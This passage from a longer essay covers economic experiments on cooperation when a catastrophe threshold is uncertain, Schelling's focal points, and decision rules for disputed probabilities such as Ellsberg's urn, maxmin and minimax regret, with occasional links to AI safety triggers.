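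Besides harmless work, a broad definition would catch some safety research that also makes models more capable, for instance by making them better at following instructions. If this research counted toward the cap, a company would probably cut it before cutting work that brings in money. Westover and Sheffield suggest that if auditors find the definition too hard to apply, it could drop the exemptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both. Dropping the safety exemption would make the auditors' job easier, but any computing a company then spent on safety would leave less for the research it most wants to do.

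## Experiments on cooperation when nobody knows where the threshold lies

Under a shared limit on AI, as under a shared limit on warming, rivals have to hold back without knowing exactly where the danger begins. Economists have tested a simple version of this problem with real money. Each member of a group can pay towards keeping everybody safe, and all of them lose if the group pays too little. In some versions, the players don't know how much the group needs to pay.

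### The chip game

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran their games at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, with students in groups of ten. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, report results from 500 players. Each had €11 to spend on chips and could buy up to ten cheap ones at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip that anybody bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, each player lost €15. (Everyone also had €20 that they could not spend, so that nobody would leave out of pocket.)

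The game was a model of climate change, although the instructions did not mention it. Cheap chips stood for ordinary cuts in emissions, and expensive ones for removing carbon dioxide from the air. The five cents stood for the benefit of slowing gradual warming, and the €15 for a catastrophe. A group could reach only 100 with cheap chips, and the threshold averaged 150, so a group that wanted to be safe had to buy expensive chips too.

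Before buying chips, each player made a non-binding proposal for the group's total and a non-binding pledge of how many they would buy themselves. The players practised five times with changing partners and then played once for real. In the versions with an uncertain threshold, they knew its range and that every value in it was equally likely. A computerised wheel picked the threshold after they had bought their chips.

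When the threshold was exactly 150, eight of the ten groups reached it. When it could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, nine of the ten groups bought too few chips to have any chance of safety, and the tenth reduced the probability of catastrophe by only seven percentage points.

Those two sets of results came from an experiment that Barrett and Dannenberg published in 2012, which also found that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not affect cooperation. If a loss is equally likely to be €10 or €20, players who care about the average result will treat it as €15, and they still know exactly how many chips the group needs.

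### The dividing line

When the threshold is known, one player's chips can determine whether the group reaches it. Suppose the threshold is 150 and nine players buy 15 chips each. If the tenth also buys 15, that player spends €6 and ends with €12.50. Buying only the ten cheap chips would save €5 but leave the group five chips short, and the player would end with €2.25. No player gains by backing out if the others do their part. Starting alone doesn't help either, because one player can buy at most 20 chips.

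Each of these outcomes is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. The players only have to settle on the good equilibrium, and talking helps them do so. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, described this as nature enforcing the agreement. In an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues, half the groups fell short of a known threshold, and Barrett thought the main reason was almost surely that the players could not communicate.

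An uncertain threshold gives each player less reason to contribute. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width W. Once the group's total is inside that range, one more chip lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1/W. Let L be the player's own loss in a catastrophe, b the direct benefit the player gets from a chip, and c the cost of an expensive chip. Buying one is worthwhile for the player if:

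L / W + b ≥ c

Rearranging this gives the widest range at which a self-interested player will still buy:

W ≤ L / (c − b) = 15 / (1 − 0.05) = 15.8

Barrett and Dannenberg call this the dividing line. The table shows what one additional expensive chip, which costs €1, is worth at each width they tested.

| Range of the threshold | Width | Value to the buyer | Value to the group of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
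| 145 to 155 | 10 | €1.55 | €15.50 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | €0.80 | €8.00 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | €0.55 | €5.50 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | €0.20 | €2.00 |

Buying the chip benefits the group at every width, but the buyer only at the narrowest. Beyond the dividing line the game becomes a prisoners' dilemma, in which players who each do what is best for themselves all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

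Suppose the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200 chips and everyone buys all 20 chips. The group is safe and each player ends with €10. A player who skipped the ten expensive chips would save €10, lose 50 cents in direct benefits and face a 10% chance of losing €15, which costs €1.50 on average. That player would end with an average of €18. If all ten players reason this way, the group buys only 100 chips, the catastrophe is certain and everyone ends with nothing.

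### What the groups did

| Threshold | Does the theory allow cooperation? | Average chips per group | Groups' chances of safety | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | Yes | 151 | Eight of ten safe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Yes | 154 | Four certain to be safe, six with a 30% to 80% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | No | 117 | None had any | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | No | 113 | None had any | 46% |
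| 100 to 200 | No | 77 | One had a 7% chance, nine had none | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where the theory predicted. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 cut the average purchase by 36 chips and left no group with any possibility of safety. Only ten groups played at each width, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The theory was much less accurate about how much people would buy. It predicted that players beyond the dividing line would buy nothing, but they bought a good deal, partly because the first ten chips were so cheap. These purchases made them very little safer. In the 140-to-160 version, the most any group bought was 139 chips, one short of the bottom of the range.

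The pledges were also misleading, because the groups with the least chance of safety pledged the most on average. As the range widened from zero to 100, the average pledge rose slightly, from 14.7 chips to 15.8, while the average purchase fell from 15.1 to 7.7.

The dividing line depends on the stakes as well as the width. If the loss had been €30 instead of €15, the line would have been at 31.6, and cooperation would have been possible in theory in every version except the widest. So the experiment can't show how precisely scientists must locate a real threshold, because that also depends on what each country stands to lose and what its contribution would cost. The players were also students risking a few euros, while governments have far more to lose and far more to contribute.

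### An uncertain threshold or none

*Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, a companion paper by Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), compared these results with a game that had no threshold and no €15 loss. In that game, chips brought only the small direct benefit, and groups bought 49 on average, compared with 77 when the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200, and 151 when it was exactly 150.

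The theory predicted no purchases in the first two cases, but the threat of a catastrophe at an unknown threshold raised contributions by more than half. The extra chips mainly reduced gradual harm, because nearly every group facing the uncertain threshold still crossed it.

The players without a threshold faced no catastrophe, so they were not worse off. The comparison is more useful for predicting what happens when people don't know that a threshold exists. Such people would presumably behave like the groups that bought 49 chips, and then suffer the catastrophe. That is a good reason to tell people about a danger even if nobody can say where it starts.

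### When the odds are unknown too

Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew that every value in the range was equally likely. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, withheld this information from some players. They gave 180 students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could contribute €0, €2 or €4. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90% of the money they had left.

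Ten groups knew that the threshold was €120. Another ten knew that it was equally likely to be any of 13 values from €0 to €240. For the last ten groups, the researchers sent one participant to another room to distribute 52 balls among the same 13 values. The participant could distribute them in any way and did not know why they were doing it. A draw from those balls later set the threshold, so not even the researchers knew the odds while the groups played.

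Groups contributed an average of €121 when they knew the threshold, €101 when they knew only the odds, and €83 when they knew neither. All ten groups that knew the threshold reached €120, compared with two of the groups that knew only the odds and none of those that knew neither.

This makes the groups with known odds look less cooperative than they were. Every euro they contributed also reduced the money they were trying to protect, and a group did best on average by stopping at €100, which is about what the typical group contributed. That total gave only a 46% chance of avoiding the loss.

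There is only weak evidence that ambiguity aversion, people's dislike of unknown probabilities, caused the further drop to €83. The groups varied a great deal, and after the researchers adjusted for each group's proposals and first-round contributions, the remaining gap between known and unknown odds was small enough to be due to chance. That adjustment may hide part of a real effect, though, because unknown odds may have lowered contributions from the first round onwards. Half of the groups with unknown odds contributed at least €12 in that round, compared with 80% of the groups that knew the odds.

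A group's first-round contributions predicted its later ones much better than its opening proposals did, especially when the odds were unknown. The group that contributed least, €26 in all, had started with €6. The most generous group with unknown odds started with €14 and reached €118. Players' own accounts suggest that they were reacting to each other, though generous people might also start high and stay high. With unknown odds, 40% of players reported contributing less than planned because others contributed little, compared with 25% with known odds and 3% with a known threshold.

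### Warnings halfway through

If cooperation depends on knowing the threshold to within a narrow range, an early warning that narrows the range might restore it. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. They used much the same ten-round game, with a threshold anywhere from $0 to $240. After the fifth round, some groups unexpectedly learned that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

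The vaguer warning had little effect. Groups that received it had, on average, a 38% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42% for groups that received no warning. The precise warning raised the chance to 61%, still well below the 90% for groups that knew the threshold from the start. With ten groups in each version, the rise from 42% to 61% could be random variation, but the increase in contributions after the precise warning was much clearer.

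Even the groups with the precise warning mostly aimed for about $120, the middle of the new range, and left themselves no safety margin. If each of the six players contributes $20, the group has an even chance of escaping the loss, and each player keeps either $20 or $2, an average of $11. If everyone contributes $2 more, the group reaches $132 and each player keeps $18 for certain, which is $7 more than that average. Only two of the ten groups reached $132. Selfishness explains part of this, because a player who contributes $20 when the other five contribute $22 does slightly better, keeping $18.50 on average.

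People may also learn from a real warning that the threshold is closer than they thought. A second experiment, Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, recruited 750 people online, with an average age of about 40, so the evidence no longer comes only from students. They played in groups of five, and each player had 40 tokens worth £0.50 apiece. Some groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens and learned halfway through that it now lay between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

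| What the group knew | Groups that contributed 150 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 from the start | 64% |
| 100 to 200 from the start | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 36% |

Both warnings made people contribute much more in the second half. Nearly all the warned groups passed 100 tokens, the middle of the original range, compared with 80% of unwarned groups that started with the same range. But the warned groups were not statistically significantly more likely to reach 150 than groups that had faced the higher uncertain threshold from the beginning.

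The warning came with only five rounds left, which made the groups' task very hard. Five players can contribute at most 100 tokens in five rounds, so a group that had contributed fewer than 50 before the warning could no longer reach 150. A group that had contributed 60 needed 90 of the possible 100.

More than a third of the groups failed even when they knew from the start that the threshold was 150. Reaching that threshold leaves each player with 10 tokens, while players in a group that contributes nothing end up with 4 each. When groups knew the threshold was 100, all of them reached it, and success at that level leaves each player with 20. Knowing the threshold may not be enough for a group to succeed if reaching it uses up most of what people are trying to save.

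### Lines that people can see

Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued that people can coordinate on a line even if its position is arbitrary. Most negotiations have many possible outcomes that both sides would accept rather than fail to agree. Each side concedes only as much as it expects the other to insist on, and the other side is making the same guess, so they tend to settle on an outcome that stands out.

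A retreating army can stop at a river because both sides expect it to make a stand there. Past the river, there is no obvious place to stop. Likewise, a negotiator who has demanded 60% can drop to 50% and hold firm, but at 49% the other side will expect further concessions. Such a line can hold even if the only argument for it is "If not here, where?"

Schelling thought that differences in kind make better lines than differences in degree. The armies of the Second World War refrained from using gas, largely without a formal agreement. "No gas" is a simpler rule than "some gas", which would require agreement on how much, where and against whom. In the Korean War, the limit on weapons separated atomic ones from all others. A limit on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to maintain, because no size stands out. Schelling did not promise that people would find a line in time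 or that it would be fair, and the only line both sides can agree on may be one that inconveniences them both unnecessarily.

By this standard, most numbers in safety rules are weak candidates. Only the agreement itself distinguishes 3.67% enrichment from 3.8%. A number can become conspicuous once enough people have agreed to it, as 2°C of warming did in 2009. But governments began discussing 1.5°C a year later, and the Paris Agreement now contains both, so a government that gives up on 1.5°C can name 2°C as the next place to stop.

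Schelling also noticed that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome might escape it by finding several definitions for every term, until the line no longer stands out. The disputes over "imminent" and "Critical" had much the same effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Can an agreed trigger replace the true threshold?

Every player in the chip game proposed a group total and saw the others' proposals, which was close to agreeing on a trigger. When the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, the average proposal was 166, but the average group bought 77. Players did not keep to the proposed totals when each of them gained by buying less.

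Each of Schelling's armies could see the other cross the river and respond by widening the war, so crossing had consequences even if the river itself had no importance. In the chip game, everyone bought once, at the same time, so nobody could respond to a broken pledge. The ten-round games did let players respond, and uncertainty seemed to do less damage there. But those games also used different costs and ranges, so the chance to respond may not be the reason.

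An agreed trigger can therefore replace knowledge of the threshold as a reason to cooperate, but only if breaking the agreement carries a penalty. The chip game shows roughly how large that penalty must be. With a range of 100 to 200, an expensive chip costs €1 and is worth €0.20 to its buyer. If each player had agreed to buy all 20 chips, a fine of more than €0.80 for each missing chip would have made keeping the agreement worthwhile. With a range of 140 to 160, a fine of just over €0.20 would be enough. Better science can therefore reduce the penalty an agreement needs by narrowing the range, though a large enough penalty can sustain cooperation even if the range stays wide.

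Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about the climate. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which enforces its rules with trade restrictions. Counting chips and collecting fines would be easy in a laboratory, but enforcement between governments or rival companies requires someone able to inspect and someone willing to impose the penalty.

Even if an agreement is perfectly enforced, the group still has to decide where to set the trigger. If the threshold lies between 100 and 200 chips and everyone keeps an agreement to buy 150 in total, the group still has a 50% chance of catastrophe. In this game the group does best by agreeing on 200, because each extra chip costs €1 and is worth €2 to the members combined. But players who choose the number themselves may well pick the middle of the range, as the Australian groups did.

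### Players who disagree about the range

In all these experiments, the players got the same information from a source they had every reason to believe, but experts who disagree about a real threshold have no such source. None of the experiments tested a dispute over probabilities, though a hypothetical variation on the chip game shows how much damage one could do. Suppose five players are convinced that the threshold lies between 145 and 155, while the other five think it could be anywhere from 100 to 200. The second five have no selfish reason to buy expensive chips. If they buy only their ten cheap chips each, the group can reach 150 at most, and only if each of the first five buys all 20.

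For one of those five, the ten expensive chips cost €10. By that player's own estimate, buying them raises the chance of safety from zero to 50%, which is worth €7.50, and brings another €0.50 in direct benefits. The total of €8 is less than the cost, so the player does better by not buying them. The doubts of half the group can therefore stop the other half from buying, even if the other half is right about the threshold.

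The players in these games had no room to dispute definitions. The wheel stopped at a number, the computer counted the chips, and everyone could see whether they had lost €15. No player could argue that buying ten chips kept a pledge of 15, or that the loss was not really a catastrophe. Governments and companies can make such arguments, which gives them another way to hold back. It might work even if the penalty were stiff, because the others would have to agree that a breach had occurred before they could impose it.

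## Decision theory for disputed probabilities

In a threshold game, players who disagree about where the threshold lies can each act on their own estimate, but a government, health agency or company has to make one decision from everybody's estimates. Under the cost-loss rule, it should act when the probability of the danger is above C/L. This requires a single probability, and the experts have supplied several. Some economists and statisticians have proposed ways to combine the estimates into one. Others reject combining them, largely because of a puzzle about an urn.

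### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player draws one ball and wins $100 if its colour matches the bet.

| The bet wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | Anywhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Anywhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

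Ellsberg thought that most people would rather bet on red than on black, and on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Experimenters later confirmed this, according to Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, a survey of the field. Each choice is easy to understand, because the player picks the bet with the known chance. But no set of probabilities fits both. Someone who prefers red to black for the money must think red more likely:

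P(red) > P(black)

The other choice implies that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). Yellow appears on both sides, so it cancels:

P(black) > P(red)

Economists call the uncertainty about black and yellow *ambiguity*, and both popular choices show ambiguity aversion. They also break a principle that the statistician Leonard Savage had made a foundation of rational choice. Under this principle, if two options give the same result in some event, that event should not affect which one a person prefers. Yellow loses both bets in the first pair and wins both in the second, so it should not affect the choice in either pair.

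In reply, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa imagined the player flipping a fair coin to choose between the two popular bets, red and black-or-yellow. Exactly one of them wins whatever ball is drawn, so the player has a 50% chance of winning. Flipping a coin between the two unpopular bets gives the same chance. It is odd to prefer each popular bet to its rival yet have no reason to prefer the coin flip between the popular bets. Brewer, another contributor to the debate, pointed out that this argument works only if people are free to bet either on an event or against it. That matters for safety decisions, because a health agency can't choose to profit from an epidemic instead of suffering from it.

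### Weights on the experts

The most conventional approach is to give each expert a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and take the average:

expected loss = w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + …

Here loss₁ is the loss that the first expert expects, and so on. This is ordinary expected utility theory, in which the best choice is the option with the best average result. The weights combine the experts' probabilities into one.

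Take analysts A and B again. Acting costs 10 and removes the loss. A expects a loss of 3 from waiting, and B expects 20. They also define a crossing differently, but suppose they have agreed on which harms to count, so that 3 and 20 are rival estimates of the same thing. If B's weight is w, acting is worthwhile when:

20w + 3(1 − w) > 10

This holds when w is above 7/17, or about 0.41. A committee that trusts the two equally should act, even though A would not.

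The weights are hard to justify. Heal and Millner (2017), in *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics*, collected twenty published probability distributions for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The distributions differ considerably, although respectable groups produced all of them. Simply averaging them would be a mistake because the groups share data, physical principles and equations, so their twenty estimates contain much less information than twenty independent ones would.

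Suppose two more analysts join the committee and agree with A. Equal weights give B one-quarter, which is below the 0.41 needed to act, so the committee waits. But if the newcomers merely reused A's data, they and A should perhaps count as one analyst. B's weight is then one-half, and the committee acts.

Heal and Millner contrast this with election forecasting, where Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight weighted polls by their past accuracy and did better than any single poll. Nobody has a comparable record for economic damage from warming, since there has been little warming so far and the economy of 2100 may not resemble that of 1950. Most of the dangers for which people want triggers also lack such a record. A committee can still choose weights, but it should expect as much argument about them as there was about the probabilities.

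### Counting bad estimates for more

In 2005 Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a rule that keeps the weights and adds a dislike of ambiguity. Economists call it *smooth ambiguity aversion*:

value = w₁ × φ(u₁) + w₂ × φ(u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the expected utility of an option according to the first expert, and φ is a curve that makes low expected utilities count for more than their weights alone would. If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as the weighted average.

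A simple version for losses is to square the loss that each expert expects. Acting is then better when:

400w + 9(1 − w) > 100

When the committee squares each expert's *expected* loss, B's weight now has to exceed only 91/391, or about 0.23. Cubing lowers the figure to 0.12, and taking the tenth power lowers it to 0.001. Squaring the possible losses, such as B's 1,000, would instead express a dislike of risk, which the committee could have even if everyone agreed on the probabilities.

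The theory does not determine whether a committee should square or cube, but the choice often makes no difference. In this example, squaring changes the decision only if B's weight lies between 0.23 and 0.41, so a committee that puts it at 0.6 does not need to debate ambiguity aversion.

### Preparing for the worst estimate

Now suppose the committee accepts B's loss of 1,000, but experts put its probability anywhere from 0.005 to 0.04 and nobody will weight these estimates. The expected loss from waiting is then between 5 and 40.

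Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's *maxmin expected utility*, published in 1989, does without weights:

value of an option = its lowest expected utility under any probability in the set

The decision-maker chooses the option for which this minimum is highest. In the committee's case, the worst expected loss is 40 for waiting and 10 for acting, so the committee acts. The rule also produces Ellsberg's choices. A bet on black might have no chance of winning, so it is worth less than a bet on red. A bet on red or yellow might have only a one-in-three chance of winning, so it is worth less than a bet on black or yellow, which has a known two-in-three chance.

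One weakness is that the most alarming expert alone determines the decision. Suppose acting costs 100 instead of 10. The committee waits, because the worst estimate is 40. If someone adds an expert who puts the probability at 0.2, the worst estimate becomes 200 and the committee acts. Anyone who wants action therefore has a strong incentive to look for such an expert, and people end up arguing about who belongs on the list.

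Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini's *variational* rule of 2006 reduces the influence of implausible estimates. It subtracts a penalty from the expected loss under each probability, with larger penalties for less plausible probabilities, and then takes the worst case. If the committee sets the newcomer's penalty at 150, the expected loss under that estimate counts as 50 instead of 200, and the committee keeps waiting. But penalties are about as hard to justify as weights.

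Others have softened maxmin by also counting the best case. In the *weighted best-and-worst rule*, which goes back to Leonid Hurwicz, a number α between 0 and 1 measures pessimism:

value = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility)

For the range from 5 to 40, acting at a cost of 10 is better when 40α + 5(1 − α) > 10, or α > 1/7, so even a fairly optimistic committee would act. *Preferences with Changing Ambiguity Aversion* (Xue, 2017) lets α vary with the options, because people seem to mind ambiguity less when they are better off overall.

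Outsiders can't easily infer α from a committee's decisions. Machina and Siniscalchi note that in Ellsberg's urn, a person with an α of two-thirds who thinks any mixture of black and yellow balls is possible makes the same choices as a pure pessimist with a narrower range. That pessimist would think that between 20 and 40 of the balls are black. A cautious decision alone therefore doesn't reveal whether the committee thinks the danger could be very large or is just pessimistic about a moderate range.

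### Regret and the status quo

Savage proposed another rule that needs no weights, *minimax regret*. For each probability, the regret of an option is how much worse it does than the best option at that probability:

regret = expected loss of the option − expected loss of the best option

The decision-maker chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose acting costs a committee 10 and waiting costs somewhere between 5 and 40. If the committee acts, its largest regret is 5, which occurs if waiting would have cost only 5. If it waits, its largest regret is 30, which occurs if waiting costs 40. The committee therefore acts, and would do so as long as acting cost less than 22.5, the middle of the range.

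This compromise between the extremes seems sensible but has an odd flaw. Suppose the committee could also expand the risky activity, which would gain 30 if the probability of disaster is at the low end and lose 100 if it is at the high end.

| Option | Regret at the low end | Regret at the high end | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Wait | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| Expand | 0 | 90 | 90 |

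The committee now waits. It rejected the new option, but adding that option changed its choice between the other two. Whoever draws up the list of options could exploit this.

Under Truman Bewley's rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected utility under *every* probability in the set. Otherwise the two are left unranked, and the decision-maker keeps the status quo. In the example, an expert at 0.005 prefers waiting and an expert at 0.04 prefers acting, so the committee keeps any protections already in place and adds none if there aren't any.

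Two committees with identical evidence can therefore do opposite things forever. This makes Bewley's rule a poor guide to where a trigger should go, but it describes fairly well how many institutions behave and shows why people fight over defaults. When Anthropic and OpenAI promised to protect models unless they could rule out a dangerous capability, they made protection the default during a dispute, while a treaty that requires unanimous evidence before anybody acts makes inaction the default.

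### When the cost of acting is disputed too

Ambiguity aversion need not favour precaution, though people often assume it does. It favoured precaution above because only the danger was in dispute. Suppose the cost of acting is also uncertain, and is probably 10 but could be 60. A vaccine might have a rare side effect, or a strike on a weapons plant might start a wider war. For the rules that need weights, the committee weights the two ends of the danger range equally and gives the cost of 60 a weight of 10%.

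| Rule | Acting costs 10 | Acting might cost 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted expected loss | Act (10 against 22.5) | Act (15 against 22.5) |
| Squared expected losses | Act (100 against 812.5) | Act (450 against 812.5) |
| Maxmin | Act (10 against 40) | Wait (60 against 40) |
| Best-and-worst, α = ½ | Act (10 against 22.5) | Wait (35 against 22.5) |
| Minimax regret | Act (5 against 30) | Wait (55 against 30) |
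| Bewley | Keep the default | Keep the default |

The committee that ignores ambiguity still acts. The pessimistic one waits because its maxmin rule now gives the small chance of a cost of 60 as much weight as it gave the high estimate of the danger before.

Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, applied the smooth rule to doctors deciding whether to treat a patient. Suppose the literature is split between a 5% and a 25% chance that the patient has a disease. On a 100-point scale, the patient's expected health without treatment might be 95 if the chance is 5% and 75 if it is 25%. With a drug that helps the sick but has side effects for the healthy, those scores might be 88.5 and 82.5. Treatment narrows the gap from 20 points to 6, so an ambiguity-averse doctor is more inclined to treat than an ambiguity-neutral one.

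Now suppose the patient is certainly ill and the dispute is about how often an operation fails. Without the operation, the patient stays at 80. With it, expected health is 95 or 75, depending on which failure rate is right. The same doctor is now more reluctant to operate, because the disputed rate affects the patient only if the operation goes ahead. Ambiguity aversion favours whichever option depends least on the disputed number, which may not be the precaution.

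Climate policy follows the same pattern. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025) describes a model by Peixin Liu and colleagues with three disputed quantities. In the model, aversion to ambiguity about the climate's sensitivity or the damage from warming raises the optimal level of emission cuts, while aversion to ambiguity about the cost of the cuts lowers it. Anyone who cites uncertainty as a reason to act should therefore check that the cost of acting is not more uncertain than the danger.

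### Learning about an unknown threshold

Experts who dispute the position of a threshold can learn from each safe step towards it, but what they learn may be that the next step is riskier. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. At the start, the next unit carries a risk of 1 in 100. If the world passes 60 safely, the threshold must lie among the remaining 40 units, so the next unit carries a risk of 1 in 40. At 90, the risk is 1 in 10.

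This gives a simple stopping rule. If each further unit brings a benefit of 20 and crossing the threshold costs 1,000, going on from x is worthwhile as long as:

1,000 / (100 − x) < 20

That means stopping at 50, long before the point where trouble is most likely. If other experts think the threshold must lie below 80, they would stop at 30, and so would a maxmin committee that listened to both groups.

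A safe record can also make further steps look much safer. Suppose one expert puts the risk of each unit at 1 in 20, another puts it at 1 in 1,000, and a committee trusts them equally. The committee's average risk for the first unit is about 1 in 39. If the pessimist were right, the chance of sixty safe units in a row would be under 5% (0.95^60). After such a run, the pessimist's weight therefore falls from 50% to about 5%, and the risk of the next unit falls to about 1 in 300.

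In both cases the committee has seen 60 safe units. It should be more worried if it started out believing a threshold lay ahead within a fixed range, and less worried if it started out unsure whether the activity was dangerous at all. People who say "nothing has happened so far" and people who say "we must be getting close" may both be reasoning correctly from different starting assumptions.

All this assumes that a crossing is visible immediately. *Acting in the Darkness*, a paper on the precautionary principle, considers a decision-maker who knows only the distribution of possible tipping points. If the damage shows up late, the calculation changes a great deal. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a crossing becomes visible only 20 units later. At 60, the lack of trouble rules out only thresholds below 40. The chance that the world has already crossed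 the threshold is one in three, and in that case stopping now is too late.

Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Ambiguous tipping points*, built aversion to this kind of ambiguity into a model of climate policy. This aversion can affect the best policy in two ways, because a policy changes the probability of reaching a tipping point and performs differently before and after one. In their numerical results, ambiguity aversion raised the best carbon tax, "but only by a small amount".

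That is one model, and Heal and Millner sharply criticize how such models estimate damage from warming. Even so, other inputs have had far larger effects. Heal and Millner quote the economist Robert Pindyck's comparison of two estimates of the social cost of carbon, the harm from emitting one more tonne. It was around $20 or less under William Nordhaus's assumptions and above $200 under Nicholas Stern's. Much of that difference came from how heavily each discounted the future, which is partly an ethical question. A committee with limited time would probably do better to debate the discount rate than the shape of φ.

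### Changing plans and refusing information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, made the best-known case against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. They argued that accepting these choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information and paying attention to irrelevant sunk costs.

A maxmin committee can refuse free information. Suppose all the experts agree that a loss of 1,000 has a probability of 0.008. Waiting has an expected loss of 8 and acting costs 10, so the committee waits. Somebody then offers a free test that will come back red or green with equal probability. Half the experts believe that the loss can occur only if the result is red, and that its probability is then 0.016. The other half believe the same about green.

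Whichever result comes back, the committee faces a probability range from 0 to 0.016. The worst expected loss from waiting is 16, so it acts and accepts a loss of 10. Before the test, the expected loss from waiting was 8, so the committee would accept an extra loss of up to 2 to avoid seeing the result. A committee that assigned weights to the two groups would never do this. If it trusted them equally, it would ignore the test. If it gave the first group a weight of 90%, it would act on red and wait on green, which would cut its expected loss from 8 to 5.8.

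Machina and Siniscalchi describe three ways to defend ambiguity aversion against such examples. All of them work, at a price.

Epstein and Schneider propose enlarging the set of probabilities until the committee's plans are consistent. Here the set would have to include the case where the danger has a probability of 0.016 whether the test shows red or green. The worst case is then 16 from the start, so the committee acts without waiting for the test and no longer changes its mind. But its decision is then based on a probability that none of its experts believes.

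Hanany and Klibanoff would have the committee keep to the plan that looked best at the beginning, which was to wait whatever the test showed. This works like a promise made in advance, and it is a decent argument for fixing a trigger before the evidence comes in. Ellsberg's urn shows the drawback. Suppose a player wins $100 if the ball is yellow, and otherwise bets on red or black after hearing that it isn't yellow. The best plan beforehand is to pick black, because the chance of black or yellow is known to be two-thirds. If yellow paid nothing, the best plan would be to pick red. So the player must choose between red and black based on a yellow prize that can no longer be won. Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected to this as attention to sunk costs.

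Siniscalchi himself proposes that people foresee how they will choose later and plan around it. The committee knows it would act after either result, so it turns down the test. Its behaviour is consistent, but it still refuses free information. This seems the worst of the three for a safety body, because outsiders would find it very hard to tell a principled refusal from a wish not to know.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also complained that the theory has no useful account of how beliefs should change with evidence. The example of the two experts who disagreed about the risk of each unit shows what they might mean. If a maxmin committee updates each expert's view separately and keeps both, the worst case stays at 1 in 20 however many units pass safely, because the pessimist always thinks the next one is just as risky. Gilboa and Schmeidler's alternative is to keep only the views that gave the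 highest probability to what happened, but that drops the pessimist after a single safe unit. A weighted committee becomes less worried gradually, which is more reasonable than either. Smooth ambiguity aversion also uses weights, so it allows the same gradual learning, which is a good reason to prefer it to maxmin when evidence will keep arriving.

Their last argument was that Ellsberg's choices come from applying a sensible habit where it isn't needed. A stranger who offers a bet with hidden odds may have arranged them, so people learn to avoid such bets and then avoid them in a laboratory too, where nobody is cheating. This is plausible, but disputes over triggers are often more like the stranger's bet than the laboratory. Iran decides which buildings inspectors can enter, and AI companies run most of the tests on their own models. Suspicion is reasonable there, but a committee can express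 it without a special rule for ambiguity, by assuming a higher probability of danger when an interested party controls the evidence.

The defenders' best argument concerns where probabilities come from. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, survey theories for beliefs that no single probability can express. Sevim and Felder summarise this side as holding that someone who has had to choose a probability somewhat arbitrarily is right to be cautious about it. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein accepted that the standard theory does not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one. It covers only how to use a belief consistently once they have it. A committee that cannot defend its weights of 0.41 and 0.59 may therefore use them consistently and still be badly wrong.

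### How common ambiguity aversion is

Experiments with Ellsberg's urns have repeatedly found ambiguity aversion since the 1960s. Most used students as subjects, but Machina and Siniscalchi list studies of business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries and managers with the same overall result. Insurance underwriters also showed ambiguity aversion.

Ambiguity aversion is far from universal, however. People often like ambiguity when a good outcome is unlikely. Ellsberg suggested an urn with ten colours, in which a player wins on only one of them. Many people might prefer an unknown mixture to a known 10% chance, because the unknown chance could be much higher. The pattern reverses for losses, where people tend to dislike ambiguity if the loss is unlikely and like it if the loss is probable. One study put the switch at a probability of about one-half. Most catastrophes that call for a trigger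 are unlikely losses, so one would expect people to be averse to ambiguity about them.

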